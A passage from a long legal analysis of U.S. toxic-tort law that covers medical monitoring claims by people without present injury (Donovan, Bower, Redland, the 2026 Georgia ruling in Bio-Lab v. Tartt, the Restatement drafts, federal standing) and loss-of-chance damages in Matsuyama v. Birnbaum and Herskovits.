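Philip Morris also argued that the claim had expired, because smokers had known for decades that smoking causes cancer. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts (2009) held that the claim could not arise until there was medical monitoring to claim for. The suit was in time if no accepted scan had existed earlier and doctors would not have monitored such patients in some other way. A smoker who later developed cancer could sue again for the cancer.

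The smokers still had to prove that Philip Morris was at fault. Tobacco Control Laws' *Donovan v. Philip Morris USA* (2014), a summary of the federal proceedings, reports that the judge denied the part of the class's request for judgment without a trial that concerned whether the company could feasibly have sold a safer cigarette. In February 2016, after a trial that centered on the cigarette's design, a federal jury in Boston found for Philip Morris. A West Virginia class of some 270,000 smokers had also lost. The Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia recounted in *In re Tobacco Litigation* (2004) that the trial judge had put the elements of a monitoring claim to the jury, which found for the tobacco companies.

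### The elements of a monitoring claim

The West Virginia elements came from *Bower v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (McGraw, 1999). Six people alleged exposure to a pile of waste glass and other debris from light bulb manufacturing that covered two acres and was 42 feet deep in places. Tests in 1994 had found 30 potentially harmful substances in the pile. None of the six had symptoms, but McGraw's opinion allowed them to claim the cost of medical tests.

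Two years earlier, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had set out its own list in *Redland Soccer v. Department of Army* (1997). Until the 1950s the U.S. Army buried waste near Harrisburg on land that later became a park. Children played soccer there from 1982 until the Army found toxic chemicals and closed the park in 1987. The players and their families, the township employees who had graded the site, and some neighbors asked for a fund to pay for medical examinations.

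| Requirement | *Redland* (Pa. 1997) | *Bower* (W. Va. 1999) | *Donovan* (Mass. 2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Greater than normal background | Significant | Enough to produce at least subcellular changes |
| Substance | Proven hazardous | Proven hazardous | Hazardous |
| Fault | Negligence | Any recognized tort | Negligence |
| Risk of serious disease | Significantly increased | Increased; the opinion adds "significantly" | Substantially increased |
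| Test | One exists that makes early detection possible | One exists that makes early detection possible | An effective test for reliable early detection |
| Benefit from treatment | Not required | Not required | Early detection and treatment must significantly reduce death or severity |
| Extra to ordinary care | Required | Required | No separate element |
| Medical need | Reasonably necessary by current scientific principles | Reasonably necessary; cost counts for little | Reasonably necessary under the doctor's standard of care |

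The proven-hazard element keeps out claims about chemicals that nobody has studied. McGraw required scientific evidence of a probable link between the compound and a human disease. Under that rule, the residents of Legler could have based a cancer claim on only some of the chemicals in their wells. A drawback is that the element gives more protection to a company that has never tested its product than to one that has.

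The exposure element excludes people who encountered a hazard only at levels common to everyone. Breyer had noted that most Americans are exposed to some benzene outside work, and none of them could sue under *Redland* on that basis. West Virginia's wording is less settled. McGraw's original opinion applies the phrase "relative to the general population" to the claimant's risk, while later opinions of the state's Supreme Court of Appeals quote it as part of the exposure element.

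The risk element sets no numerical threshold. McGraw and Spina both followed a Utah decision, *Hansen v. Mountain Fuel Supply*, in holding that a claimant need not quantify the increase in risk. In *Sterling*, a 25 to 30% risk was too small for compensation, but a monitoring claim can succeed on an added risk of 1% if experts call it significant and a doctor would act on it.

Because a claim requires a test, whether it can succeed depends on the disease. Asbestos can cause lung cancer, which a scan can catch early. It also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, for which no screening test has been shown to save lives. McGraw allowed a claimant whose disease has no test to return to court if someone develops one.

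The rule that a test must go beyond ordinary care addresses Breyer's doubt about colon screening. A federal appeals court that had predicted Pennsylvania law explained that without this rule, a polluter would become the health insurer of everyone near its site, liable for checkups they should have anyway. The rule is hard to apply, as the soccer players' case shows. Susan Daum, the physician who had priced the tests in *Ayers*, recommended tests including blood counts, urinalysis and, for people over 40, yearly chest X-rays. She described the list as the usual examinations for adults, though more urgent for these people. The federal court threw out the claim because of that remark. The state court, considering the same report, pointed out that the Army's own expert had identified four tests that were not in the American Cancer Society's guidelines, and let the claim proceed.

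Whether a test is extra also depends on what the court compares it with. A yearly chest X-ray is extra for Buckley compared with what an average man his age needs, but it may not be extra compared with what Buckley, a smoker, would have needed if he had never worked with asbestos. The court has to choose a baseline, as the designer of an impact penalty does, although this parallel is an inference that neither judges nor designers have drawn.

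Maynard, dissenting in *Bower v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1999), predicted that nearly every West Virginian would become a potential plaintiff, including people who launder hotel linen or handle ink at a newspaper. As the elements are written, he was wrong, because a hotel worker would still need to show a defendant at fault, a proven hazard and a need for tests that a doctor would not otherwise order. But most of the elements depend on words such as "significant" and "reasonably necessary", and each side hires its own experts to interpret them.

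### Whether a treatment must exist

The Utah court in *Hansen* required that early detection be beneficial, meaning that a treatment exists that can alter the course of the illness. The Pennsylvania and West Virginia courts dropped this requirement. Both thought it unfair to make a claim depend on the medicine available at the time of trial. McGraw also quoted a Louisiana judge, Chief Justice Calogero, who argued that even someone with an incurable disease benefits from knowing, because they can put their finances in order, change how they live and reconcile with estranged relatives. A clean result gives temporary peace of mind.

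McGraw went further than the Pennsylvania court. Utah barred recovery for tests that a reasonable doctor would not prescribe because their price, frequency or danger outweighed the benefit. McGraw gave price and frequency little weight and let doctors base their recommendation partly on the patient's wish to know.

The possibility of future treatments is a weak reason to pay for tests now. If a treatment appears in ten years, the claimant could sue then, which is what McGraw offered to people whose disease has no test. Peace of mind is a better reason, but it concerns distress, for which courts had mostly refused to compensate healthy people. This reason also assumes that testing calms people, and tests raise many false alarms. The Massachusetts court required proof that early detection and treatment would significantly reduce the risk of death or the severity of the disease, and the evidence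 on screening mostly supports that requirement.

### What screening does for people without symptoms

When Spina wrote in 2009, no large randomized trial had shown that low-dose CT prevents deaths. The National Lung Screening Trial showed this in 2011. Researchers assigned 53,454 current and former heavy smokers, aged 55 to 74, to three yearly CT scans or three yearly chest X-rays. Lung cancer killed 247 people per 100,000 person-years in the CT group and 309 in the X-ray group, a 20% reduction with CT. CT prevented about one lung cancer death for every 320 people scanned.

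About 24% of the CT scans were positive, and 96% of those positive results were false alarms. Most false alarms led only to more scans, but some people had biopsies or surgery for cancers they did not have. Screening can also find tumors that would never have caused trouble. At first this seemed to have happened, because the CT group had 1,060 cancers and the X-ray group had 941. With longer follow-up the totals were 1,701 and 1,681, so most of the extra cancers had just been found earlier.

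Other tests have done worse. In a U.S. National Cancer Institute trial of about 155,000 people, yearly chest X-rays made almost no difference to lung cancer deaths, with 1,213 in the screened group and 1,230 in the group given ordinary care. The same trial offered half of 78,216 women a blood test and ultrasound for ovarian cancer. Of the women offered these tests, 118 died of the disease, compared with 100 of the others. More than 3,200 women had false alarms, 1,080 of them had surgery as a result, and 163 suffered a serious complication.

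These results show a problem with the rule that a test must go beyond ordinary care. The chest X-ray was one of the four tests on which Daum's list differed from the guidelines. Guidelines often omit a test because nobody has shown that it helps people at ordinary risk, so the rule encourages claimants to seek tests with weak evidence. A test that doesn't help people at ordinary risk may still be worthwhile for those at high risk, but a claimant should have to show that.

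The benefit of scanning depends heavily on the size of the risk. Stephanie Kovalchik and colleagues (2013) divided the people in the lung trial, all heavy smokers, into five groups by their predicted chance of dying from lung cancer. Preventing one death would require scanning 5,276 people in the lowest-risk group but only 161 in the highest. A person whose exposure adds a little to a small background risk would gain still less from scanning and would face much the same chance of a false alarm. Courts that refuse to ask how large the increase is therefore miss information about whether testing is worthwhile.

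Checkups for the 140 Grand Central workers, at $34,200 each, would come to $4.8 million. On the experts' figures, asbestos would kill between one and seven of the men. If the checkups prevented a fifth of those deaths, as CT screening did for lung cancer, the cost per death avoided would be roughly $3.4 million to $17 million. The checkups would also catch some cancers that asbestos had not caused, which would lower this cost, but they would do little for mesothelioma, which would raise it.

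The Massachusetts smokers had the stronger medical case. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, whose recommendations largely determine which tests American insurers must cover without charge, endorsed yearly low-dose CT for heavy smokers in 2013. In 2021 it lowered the thresholds to age 50 and 20 pack-years, the figures in the *Donovan* complaint. But the endorsement also strengthens Breyer's point about insurance. Once a test becomes standard care for a group, most of its members can get it without suing, and a suit mainly decides whether the insurer or the wrongdoer pays.

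### Lump sums and supervised funds

If Buckley had received a lump sum and given up his checkups after ten years, he could have kept the rest of the $34,200. A court-supervised fund, the form New Jersey had recommended in *Ayers*, would have paid only $9,500 for those ten years. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania preferred a fund in cases of mass exposure, in part because it encourages people to have the tests. It told trial judges to appoint an administrator, set up a procedure for reviewing and paying claims, and charge the running costs to the defendant.

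McGraw declined to require a fund and left the choice to trial judges, which troubled even some who accepted the claim. The following year, Smith Wolfe (2000) argued for funds in *Recovery of Medical Monitoring Costs*, published in the state's law review. Maynard (2004), in *In re Tobacco Litigation (Medical Monitoring Cases)*, accepted *Bower* as settled law but recalled that he had at least opposed letting claimants spend the money on anything except tests.

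Paying for tests through a fund addresses the objection that healthy people receive a windfall. If research discredits a test, as it did the chest X-ray, the fund's administrator can drop it. The administrator can also bill a claimant's insurer first if the court allows it. But a fund does little to limit the number of people who could claim, or to make it easier to decide which tests go beyond routine care. It also ties the parties together for decades, and the court has to secure the money at the start in case the defendant later can't pay.

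A monitoring fund may pay for very little. In a settlement over PFOA, an industrial chemical that had reached drinking water in West Virginia and Ohio, DuPont agreed to spend up to $235 million on monitoring if a panel of scientists linked the chemical to disease. The panel found probable links to six diseases, yet the program has paid out only a small fraction of that sum. If people stayed away because they did not need the tests, the fund saved money that a lump sum would have wasted. But if they had not heard of the program or found it tiresome, the polluter kept the savings and the sick were diagnosed late. The smokers in *Donovan* seem to have seen this danger, because they asked for staff, notices, record-keeping and follow-up as well as scans. Spina considered only the two named smokers, for whom money would be an adequate remedy, and left the idea of a program to the class stage.

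### The need for tests as the injury

All of these courts except the U.S. Supreme Court had to explain what a healthy claimant has lost. Most of them adopted the explanation given by the federal court that predicted Pennsylvania law. Like *Ayers*, it separates the price of the tests from the value of a future disease, so the jury only has to decide whether the claimant needs the tests. McGraw relied on the broad definition of injury in the *Restatement (Second)* and held that people have a legally protected interest in avoiding expensive examinations. A dissenting justice on the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia later made the same point by saying that these people get a bill every time they see the doctor.

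This does solve the problem of proof, because the claimant is proving something about the present. Buckley's chance of dying from the exposure was 5% at most, far below the 50% threshold. But the chance that a careful doctor would order extra tests for him could well have been above 50%, and the price of a test is easy to establish.

But the need for tests comes entirely from the risk. A doctor orders them because the chance of disease is high enough to act on, so the doctor now decides how much risk should count, instead of the jury. Doctors also consider whether a test will do the patient more good than harm, so they may sensibly order a cheap, harmless test for a tiny risk and advise against a dangerous test for a large one. What a defendant owes therefore depends more on the tests available than on the danger it created. Under this rule, a company that doubles its neighbors' risk of a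 cancer that no test can detect owes them nothing, while a company that slightly raises the risk of an easily detected cancer pays for tests every year.

The example of the man knocked down by a motorcyclist is not quite like Buckley's claim. The man's tests show whether the accident has already hurt him, and if they come back clean he needs no more. Buckley's checkups watch for a disease that may begin in twenty years, so a clean result rules it out only for that year. The motorcycle case is also easier because the man was physically struck, and Breyer distinguished the federal decision it comes from on that ground.

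Another difficulty is that courts usually refuse damages for negligence that costs people money without hurting their bodies or property. The need for tests is a financial loss of that kind, so a court that calls it an injury is making an exception and has to justify it on other grounds. The California court did so in a passage that McGraw adopted, arguing that early diagnosis saves lives, that making polluters pay for tests discourages careless dumping, and that it would be unjust to leave the bill with the person exposed. These are good reasons to make the polluter pay even if nobody calls the bill an injury.

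Judges in West Virginia did not fully accept the theory either. They later barred punitive damages in monitoring cases because the claimants had suffered no physical injury. Albright (2005), in *Stern v. Chemtall Incorporated*, wrote that monitoring should be a remedy for an injured person, not a separate ground for suing.

In Massachusetts, the smokers had to show both a doctor's recommendation and damage to their cells. The cell damage gives the court a bodily change to identify as the injury. But two people with the same exposure, risk and doctor's advice could get different rulings because a laboratory can find altered cells in only one of them.

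## A chemical fire in Georgia and the division among state courts: Bio-Lab v. Tartt

People sued Bio-Lab, a maker of swimming pool chemicals, over a fire at its plant in Conyers, Georgia, and asked for medical tests. Unlike the smokers in *Donovan*, who could show damaged cells, they claimed no bodily injury. In August 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court explained how a judge should approach their request but did not decide whether it should succeed.

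### The fire and the class action

On the morning of September 29, 2024, a Bio-Lab employee heard a popping sound in a warehouse and saw that a water-reactive product was wet. Fire officials blamed a faulty sprinkler head, according to CBS News' *Georgia Supreme Court sends lawsuit over BioLab chemical fire back to federal court* (2026). The chemicals in the building included TCCA, a pool disinfectant that heats up and gives off chlorine gas when a little water touches it. The county told more than 17,000 people to leave and more than 90,000 to stay indoors, in most cases for over a week.

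Judge Sarah Geraghty of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarized the residents' allegations in *In re Bio-Lab Class Actions* (2025), including that hundreds of people went to emergency rooms and clinics. Residents and businesses filed more than twenty class actions, which the court combined into one. The proposed class included everyone who had lived, worked, owned property or run a business within 25 miles of the plant, far more people than the county evacuated. The plaintiffs sued for negligence, trespass, nuisance and strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. They sought damages and a medical monitoring program paid for by the defendants.

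The complaint left out claims for personal injury, although one of the named plaintiffs, a teacher who was at church near the plant, described coughing, headaches and shortness of breath. The plaintiffs may have left these claims out because symptoms differ from person to person, which makes injury claims hard to bring as a class. As a result, the request for tests had to succeed without relying on a physical injury, and Bio-Lab asked Geraghty to dismiss it for that reason.

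Georgia precedent did not settle the matter. In 1989 a state appeals court ruled against a family whose children had a pesticide by-product in their blood after their home was carelessly treated. The court required evidence that the chemical had caused disease or would do so. But as Geraghty noted, it did not clearly separate damages for the risk of disease from the cost of medical tests. In 2007 a federal appeals court, in an unpublished opinion that is not binding precedent, read the decision as barring monitoring claims.

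In 2019, the Georgia Supreme Court decided *Collins v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic*. A hacker had stolen the personal data of at least 200,000 patients. The clinic's lawyers argued that nobody had yet lost anything, but the court let the patients' suit proceed because they alleged an "imminent and substantial" risk of identity theft. In a footnote, the court declined to say what this meant for medical monitoring.

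A federal judge who must apply unclear state law can send a question to the state's highest court. In September 2025 Geraghty asked the Georgia justices whether people who had come into contact with toxic substances, but claimed no present physical injury, could obtain monitoring as equitable relief, meaning a court order to do something rather than an award of damages. She also asked what they would have to show if they could.

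### An injury first, then the conditions for an order

Seven justices ruled on August 18, 2026, with two others disqualified. In *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al*, Bethel (2026) wrote that a trial judge should first ask whether the plaintiff has alleged an injury that Georgia law recognizes and, if so, whether that injury meets the usual conditions for equitable relief.

An invasion of property satisfies the first step, as a physical injury does, and a landowner can win a token sum for it without proving any loss. Like the *Restatement (Second)*, Bethel treated an injury as separate from any harm that follows it. He also cited *Collins* for the rule that alleging imminent and substantial harm is enough at the start of a case.

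The second step is harder for claimants. A judge cannot order equitable relief if damages would be adequate or if the order would be contrary to law. The threatened injury must also be imminent, and fear of injury alone is not enough. Bethel left Geraghty to apply these rules to the fire, because applying them himself would have meant deciding Bio-Lab's motion for her.

The residents can probably show some injury, because they allege that smoke and debris settled on their land. It is less clear that this injury helps them get medical tests, because a trespass harms an owner's interest in land, while the tests would screen people for disease. Class members who only worked in the area and owned no property there would have to rely on the risk itself.

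The main obstacle for the residents is the word "imminent." The patients in *Collins* faced a thief who could sell their data at any time. A cancer that might appear twenty years after a fire is nearly the opposite of imminent, yet monitoring is useful because such diseases develop slowly. The residents' best reply is that they need the tests now, even if the disease is far off. Courts in Pennsylvania and West Virginia adopted that theory of injury, and Bethel neither accepted nor rejected it.

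The requirement that damages be inadequate is also difficult for the residents to meet. If Georgia law lets a healthy person recover the price of tests, Bio-Lab can argue that money is enough without an order. If it doesn't, Bio-Lab can argue that the order would give the residents what the law denies them. The residents need a reason to prefer a program to cash, such as the follow-up and record-keeping that the Massachusetts smokers asked for.

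Geraghty had also asked about the standard for this remedy. Bethel thought state law decides whether a plaintiff in federal court can get an injunction, but federal law probably decides what the injunction contains. He relied on a 1980 case in which a federal judge ordered a company to recall products from its customers, even though no New York state court had ever ordered such a recall. By that reasoning, Geraghty could set up a monitoring program that no Georgia court has approved. Bethel acknowledged that the precedents were unclear and said his court might take up the question later if federal judges disagreed with him.

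The defendants did not get the flat rule they wanted, barring medical monitoring claims without physical injury. But Alston & Bird advises defendants to challenge these claims at both steps and to look for a chance to bring the larger question back to the Georgia justices. The case has returned to Geraghty.

### New Hampshire, Colorado and Vermont

In 2023 the New Hampshire Supreme Court answered a similar question from a federal judge in *Brown v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics*. The plaintiffs lived near a plant in Merrimack that had released PFOA, the chemical in the DuPont settlement. The court held that an increased risk of disease is not a legal injury, whether the claimant presents monitoring as a separate claim or as a remedy for another wrong. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, discuss the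 decision with approval. Both are lawyers at a firm known for defending companies.

Delaware's highest court reached the same result later that year, in a case brought by people who lived near a plant that had released ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer. The judges thought that the objections in *Buckley* still held 26 years later. In *Smith v. Terumo BCT* (2025), the Colorado Court of Appeals rejected a monitoring claim by neighbors of a Lakewood plant that uses ethylene oxide to sterilize medical equipment. The neighbors alleged no present physical injury, and the court reasoned that the state's tort law compensates people for injuries and that a raised risk is not an injury. The Court of Appeals is an intermediate court, so the Colorado Supreme Court could still disagree.

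These courts stopped at the first of Bethel's two steps. They decided that a risk is not an injury, so they had no reason to consider whether ordering tests would be fair or useful. The main argument for this approach is that it makes outcomes predictable. But the reasoning is weak where it only repeats that tort law requires an injury, which nobody disputes. The plaintiffs claim that needing expensive tests because of someone else's carelessness is an injury. To reject that claim, courts have to rely on practical objections, such as the number of claimants and the weakness of many tests.

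Several courts have said that any change should come from legislators. Vermont's legislature acted in 2022, after PFOA from a former Saint-Gobain plant in Bennington reached private wells. Governor Phil Scott had vetoed earlier bills in 2018 and 2019, citing possible costs to employers and insurers. The statute he signed lets a person without a present injury or disease sue for medical monitoring. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's wrongful conduct exposed her to a proven toxic substance, that the substance has a probable link to a latent disease, and that her risk of that disease has increased. She does not have to show that she is likely to fall ill. The money goes to a court-supervised monitoring program.

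Vermont addressed the fear of endless claims by limiting who can be sued. Its statute covers only owners of "large facilities", as Bexis (2023), the pen name of the defense lawyer James Beck, points out. That protects small businesses from claims that would ruin them, but the limit has little to do with what claimants need. A small workshop can contaminate a well as badly as a factory can, and the family that drank from it would need the same medical tests.

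Shortly before the statute passed, Saint-Gobain had agreed to settle a class action in Bennington for $34 million, including about $6 million for monitoring. Healthy people in Merrimack, less than 100 miles away, had drunk water containing the same chemical, but under *Brown* they could not make the company pay for tests.

### Why the counts of states differ

In explaining why she needed help, Geraghty quoted an estimate that about half of the jurisdictions that have considered monitoring without present injury allow it. The estimate came from a draft by the American Law Institute, the private body of judges, professors and lawyers that writes the *Restatements*. In an appendix, the professors in charge of the draft listed 16 states and the District of Columbia as allowing or appearing to allow such claims, and 19 states as refusing or appearing to refuse them. Beck and another defense lawyer,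 John Beisner, counted 14 jurisdictions in favor and 28 against.

Part of the gap comes from states that require some bodily change but no symptoms, including Massachusetts (because of *Donovan*), Minnesota and New York. The reporters counted all three as allowing monitoring without present injury, with a note about the condition. Beck counted them as refusing it, because they do require an injury, even if a tiny one. His classification is more accurate if the question is which states require no bodily change at all. The reporters' classification better reflects how a smoker who feels well would fare, since such a smoker can win in Massachusetts.

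States also differ on whether monitoring is a separate claim or a remedy for another wrong, such as negligence. Nevada's highest court rejected the separate claim in 2001 but allowed the remedy in 2014, so its decisions can be cited on either side.

Those counting the states also disagree about what evidence of a state's law to accept. Beck included federal judges' predictions of what a state's courts would do, as well as trial court rulings. He complains that the reporters discounted most federal predictions but kept the ones that favored their rule, including Colorado's. Such predictions can be unreliable: both he and the reporters had counted Colorado among the states that allow monitoring, but the Colorado Court of Appeals then ruled otherwise in *Smith*.

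Georgia's position was also disputed. Beck counted it among the states that reject medical monitoring claims, based on the 1989 decision and the federal rulings that followed it. The reporters cited the footnote in *Collins* as a reason for doubt. Bethel's opinion supports them, since a court with a settled rule against monitoring could easily have answered Geraghty's question.

Plaintiffs' lawyers don't need to compile their own list of courts, because the Institute's finding that "approximately half" accept monitoring claims already helps them. The Institute's reporters first said that a slim majority of courts accepted these claims, but dropped that after criticism. Their other view, that there is no clear trend, is less convincing. As Schwartz and Appel note, most state high courts that considered the issue after *Buckley* refused these claims, including all three that decided it between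 2020 and 2023. Georgia then left the question undecided.

### What the Restatement provides

The *Restatements* are not law, but judges often follow them, so lawyers on both sides fought hard over the Institute's rule on monitoring. The first draft of the rule, in 2020, let healthy people recover monitoring costs, and so did every later draft.

Members debated a version in May 2023. According to the American Law Institute, they ran out of time before voting on whether to approve it. They rejected four motions to amend it. One would have required a present physical injury. Another would have had the Institute take no position and instead publish a description of each state's law.

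Schwartz and Appel reprint the 2023 text, which makes a wrongdoer liable for the cost of monitoring "even absent manifestation of present bodily harm" on five conditions. The wrongdoer must have exposed the person to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm, and the wrongful conduct must be the reason that person needs monitoring. A testing program must make earlier detection and treatment possible and beneficial, differ from what doctors normally recommend, and be reasonably necessary by current medical standards. Pennsylvania and West Virginia had dropped the condition about beneficial treatment.

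The comments to that draft explain what "significantly" means without setting a number. Doubling or tripling a risk may be insignificant if the risk stays tiny, but raising a cancer risk from 0.8% to 2% is well above the threshold. Because the rule depends on the absolute increase in risk, it can give the opposite result from the doubling-of-risk threshold. A rise from one in a million to three in a million would probably be too small, but the woman with the contaminated well would have a good argument if a useful test exists for her cancer.

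Unlike the law of nearly every state, the 2023 rule did not require a toxic substance. Beck found only one jurisdiction, Nevada, that also lacked this requirement. The comments favored a court-supervised fund in all but exceptional cases. Courts could excuse a defendant who had exposed so many people that paying for their tests would leave too little money for those who became ill. This provision responds to the asbestos bankruptcies, but it also gives the most protection to defendants who endangered the most people.

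Schwartz and Appel quote the reporters' early 2024 revision as covering a "significantly increased risk of a particular serious future bodily harm". The added word "particular" seems to require a claimant to name the disease. Schwartz and Appel report that the rule still lets people without a present physical injury recover, although the reporters object in new comments to the label "no-injury" monitoring, presumably because they regard the need for tests as the injury.

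The American Law Institute's *Daily Update* (2024) records that in May 2024 a motion to replace the rule's text failed and members approved the draft. A year later they approved the whole volume, *Miscellaneous Provisions*. According to the press release *Torts* (2025), approved drafts are the Institute's official position until it publishes the final text, which may include editorial changes. Bethel cited the 2024 draft for its definition of monitoring and its account of the disagreement among courts, but did not adopt its rule.

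Opponents fairly complain that the rule is not a restatement in the ordinary sense, since no state's law matches it exactly. The Institute's manual allows reporters to choose a minority rule if they explain why it is better, so a judge should follow the text only as far as its reasons are persuasive. Those reasons are strongest where a useful test exists and weakest where thousands of people have had a slight exposure.

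### Standing in federal court

A claimant in federal court must also have standing, whatever state law provides. The U.S. Constitution limits federal judges to actual cases and controversies, and the Supreme Court has interpreted this to require that each plaintiff have a concrete injury, traceable to the defendant, that the court can remedy.

The leading case on risk is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a dispute over credit reports. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses and kept the rest in its own files. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 had standing to seek damages for the false alerts. Justice Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver. She runs a risk, but she has no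 claim for damages unless the driver hits her.

The ruling leaves two possible routes to standing for someone who has breathed toxic smoke. The justices accepted that a risk can support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, which is close to the language of *Collins*. They also left room for cases in which the risk causes a separate, present harm, such as distress. A claimant seeking medical monitoring would argue that her medical bills are such a harm. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court had ruled that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a hypothetical harm. She would reply that paying for a test a careful doctor would order is a response to more than her own fear.

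The Bio-Lab residents asked for an injunction, which may therefore be easier to obtain in federal court than a lump sum. But an injunction doesn't fit their claim well, because injunctions against a risk usually prevent the risk from arising, and the residents have already breathed the smoke. An order to pay for years of tests also looks a lot like damages.

Appeals courts have not settled the matter. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit held that patients with a heart device that raised their risk of harm had standing to ask for monitoring. In 2023 it ordered the dismissal of a suit by Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter who had PFAS, the group of chemicals that includes PFOA, in his blood. The trial judge had approved a class that, as Bexis noted, covered nearly all 11.8 million residents of Ohio. The appeals court ruled against Hardwick because he could not trace the chemicals in his blood to any particular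 manufacturer, so it did not need a general rule on risk. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived a West Virginia monitoring claim over ethylene oxide that a trial judge had dismissed for lack of standing.

A defendant who wins on standing in federal court may still face the claim in state court. If the defendant moved the case from state court, the federal judge has to send it back, and state judges can apply their own rules on who may sue. The Bio-Lab class action began in federal court, so a finding of no standing would end it there, but the residents could refile in a Georgia court if the deadline had not passed. The Georgia justices could then no longer leave the form of the order to federal law, and might have to decide whether Georgia law allows a monitoring program.

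## Compensating a lost chance of survival: Matsuyama v. Birnbaum and Gregg v Scott

Many American courts allow loss-of-chance claims by cancer patients or their families but refuse to compensate a healthy person for a raised risk of cancer. Massachusetts accepted loss-of-chance claims in July 2008. The next year, in *Donovan*, its highest court let healthy smokers claim the cost of chest scans.

### A missed stomach cancer

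Kimiyoshi Matsuyama was 42 when he first saw Neil Birnbaum, an internist, in July 1995, complaining of heartburn and difficulty breathing when he ate. He had smoked, and he had lived in Korea and Japan until he was 24. Birnbaum knew that this background gave Matsuyama a much higher risk of stomach cancer than most Americans have, but he diagnosed acid reflux and recommended over-the-counter medicine. The pain got worse. In 1998 a test found *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium associated with stomach cancer, but nobody told Matsuyama about the association. Birnbaum did not order tests that could show a tumor until May 1999. They showed one, and Matsuyama died that October, leaving a wife and a young son.

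Doctors classify stomach cancer by stage and usually measure success by the share of patients alive after five years. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the expert for Matsuyama's widow put that share at 60 to 80% for stage 1, 30 to 50% for stage 2 and under 4% for stage 4. The jury found that when Birnbaum was first negligent, Matsuyama had stage 2 cancer and a 37.5% chance of survival.

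Under the ordinary rule, Matsuyama's family would have received nothing for his death, because he would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Chief Justice Marshall pointed out that this rule protects a doctor, however careless, from paying for the death of any patient whose chance of survival was already below 50 percent. Birnbaum's practice also had a financial reason to do less, because its contract with Matsuyama's insurer rewarded it for keeping testing costs down.

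Marshall answered by changing what counts as the injury. She reasoned that a patient's probability of survival is part of his condition, so a doctor who reduces it has already injured him. The family must still prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the doctor's negligence reduced the chance, but not that it caused the death. The defendants called a statistical chance of survival a "mere possibility", the phrase the federal judges had used in *Sterling* for a 25 to 30% risk of disease. Marshall replied that the size of a probability is separate from how confidently experts can estimate it, so a well-supported estimate of 49% is no more speculative than a well-supported estimate of 51%.

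### Working out the award

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted a formula for proportional liability that many other states use:

$$A = D\,(p - q)$$

Here $D$ is the full compensation for the death, $p$ is the patient's chance of survival with careful treatment, $q$ is the chance the negligence left him, and $A$ is the award. The jury set $D$ at $875,000 and $p$ at 37.5%. The trial judge had not told them to subtract $q$, so they awarded 37.5% of $875,000, or $328,125. A defense expert had put survival at stage 4 at less than 5%. With $q$ at 5%, the award would have been $284,375, but the defendants' lawyers had not specifically objected to the missing instruction, so the larger sum stood, apart from a later reduction for Social Security benefits. The jury also awarded $160,000 for pain, which needed no discount because the negligence had probably caused the pain.

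The subtraction matters more when the patient still has some chance of survival left. In Marshall's example, the full loss is $600,000 and the patient's chance drops from 45% to 15%, so the family receives 30% of the loss, or $180,000.

Rhee, in *Loss of Chance, Probabilistic Cause, and Damage Calculations* (2013), argued that courts using this method have misunderstood probabilistic causation. The formula does leave out the patient's death. Of 100 patients like the one in Marshall's example, 45 would survive with careful treatment and 15 would survive without it. Careless treatment therefore leaves 85 dead, and the negligence caused 30 of those deaths, assuming that it saved nobody. The probability that it caused any one of the deaths is 30 in 85, or about 35%. If only the families of the dead can sue, each should receive about $212,000 for the doctors to pay for all the harm they did. An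 award of $180,000 is right only if all 100 patients collect, including the 15 who live.

The same correction works against some patients with good odds. If negligence cuts a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 40% and he dies, a court may award the full loss because he would probably have survived with proper care. But of 100 such patients, 60 die, 20 of them because of the negligence, so the chance that negligence caused his death is one third.

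### King's article and the Herskovits case

Joseph King, a law professor, supplied the formula and most of the theory in a 1981 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He thought courts were confusing what the defendant had destroyed with what it was worth. In his view, a doctor who wipes out a 40% chance of recovery has certainly destroyed something, and its value is 40% of the value of a recovery. King applied the same discount to good odds, arguing that a court awards too much if it treats a lost 95% chance as a certainty.

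Two years later the Washington Supreme Court decided *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative*. Leslie Herskovits had lung cancer that his doctors diagnosed late, and the delay cut his chance of living five years from 39% to 25%. After he died, a majority let his family's claim go to a jury but disagreed about why. Justice Dore would have let the jury find that the increased risk was a substantial factor in the death. Justice Pearson followed King and treated the lost chance as the injury.

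Pearson's version keeps the usual standard of proof but changes the injury the family must prove. Dore's keeps the death as the injury but accepts weaker proof of its cause. Vaughan Black, a Canadian law professor, also classed the doctrine as an exception to the usual rule on causation in *Ghost of a chance*, which discusses the English case *Gregg v Scott*.

The choice between these versions affects how much the family receives. If the full loss in *Herskovits* were a hypothetical $600,000, King's formula would give the family 14% of it, or $84,000. Under a relaxed test of causation, a jury that holds the doctor liable may award the whole loss, and otherwise the family gets nothing. Marshall quoted a 2005 American Law Institute draft that criticized relaxed tests for leaving so much to each jury's inclination.

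The two versions also differ in how well they fit wrongful death statutes, which let a family sue over a relative's death. The Massachusetts statute covers anyone who negligently "causes the death of a person", which suits Dore's version better than Pearson's. Because Marshall had held that the injury was the lost chance and not the death, she had to argue that the two claims were similar enough for the statute to cover both. Missouri's highest court refused to read its own wrongful death statute that broadly and sent such families to a different statute.

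A patient who recovers is the clearest test of whether the lost chance is itself the harm. Suppose a careless doctor cuts a woman's chance of survival from 45% to 15%, and she survives anyway. If the lost chance is the harm, she suffered it on the day the doctor sent her home, and she should collect $180,000 despite her good health. If the doctrine only relaxes the proof of what caused a death, she has no claim.

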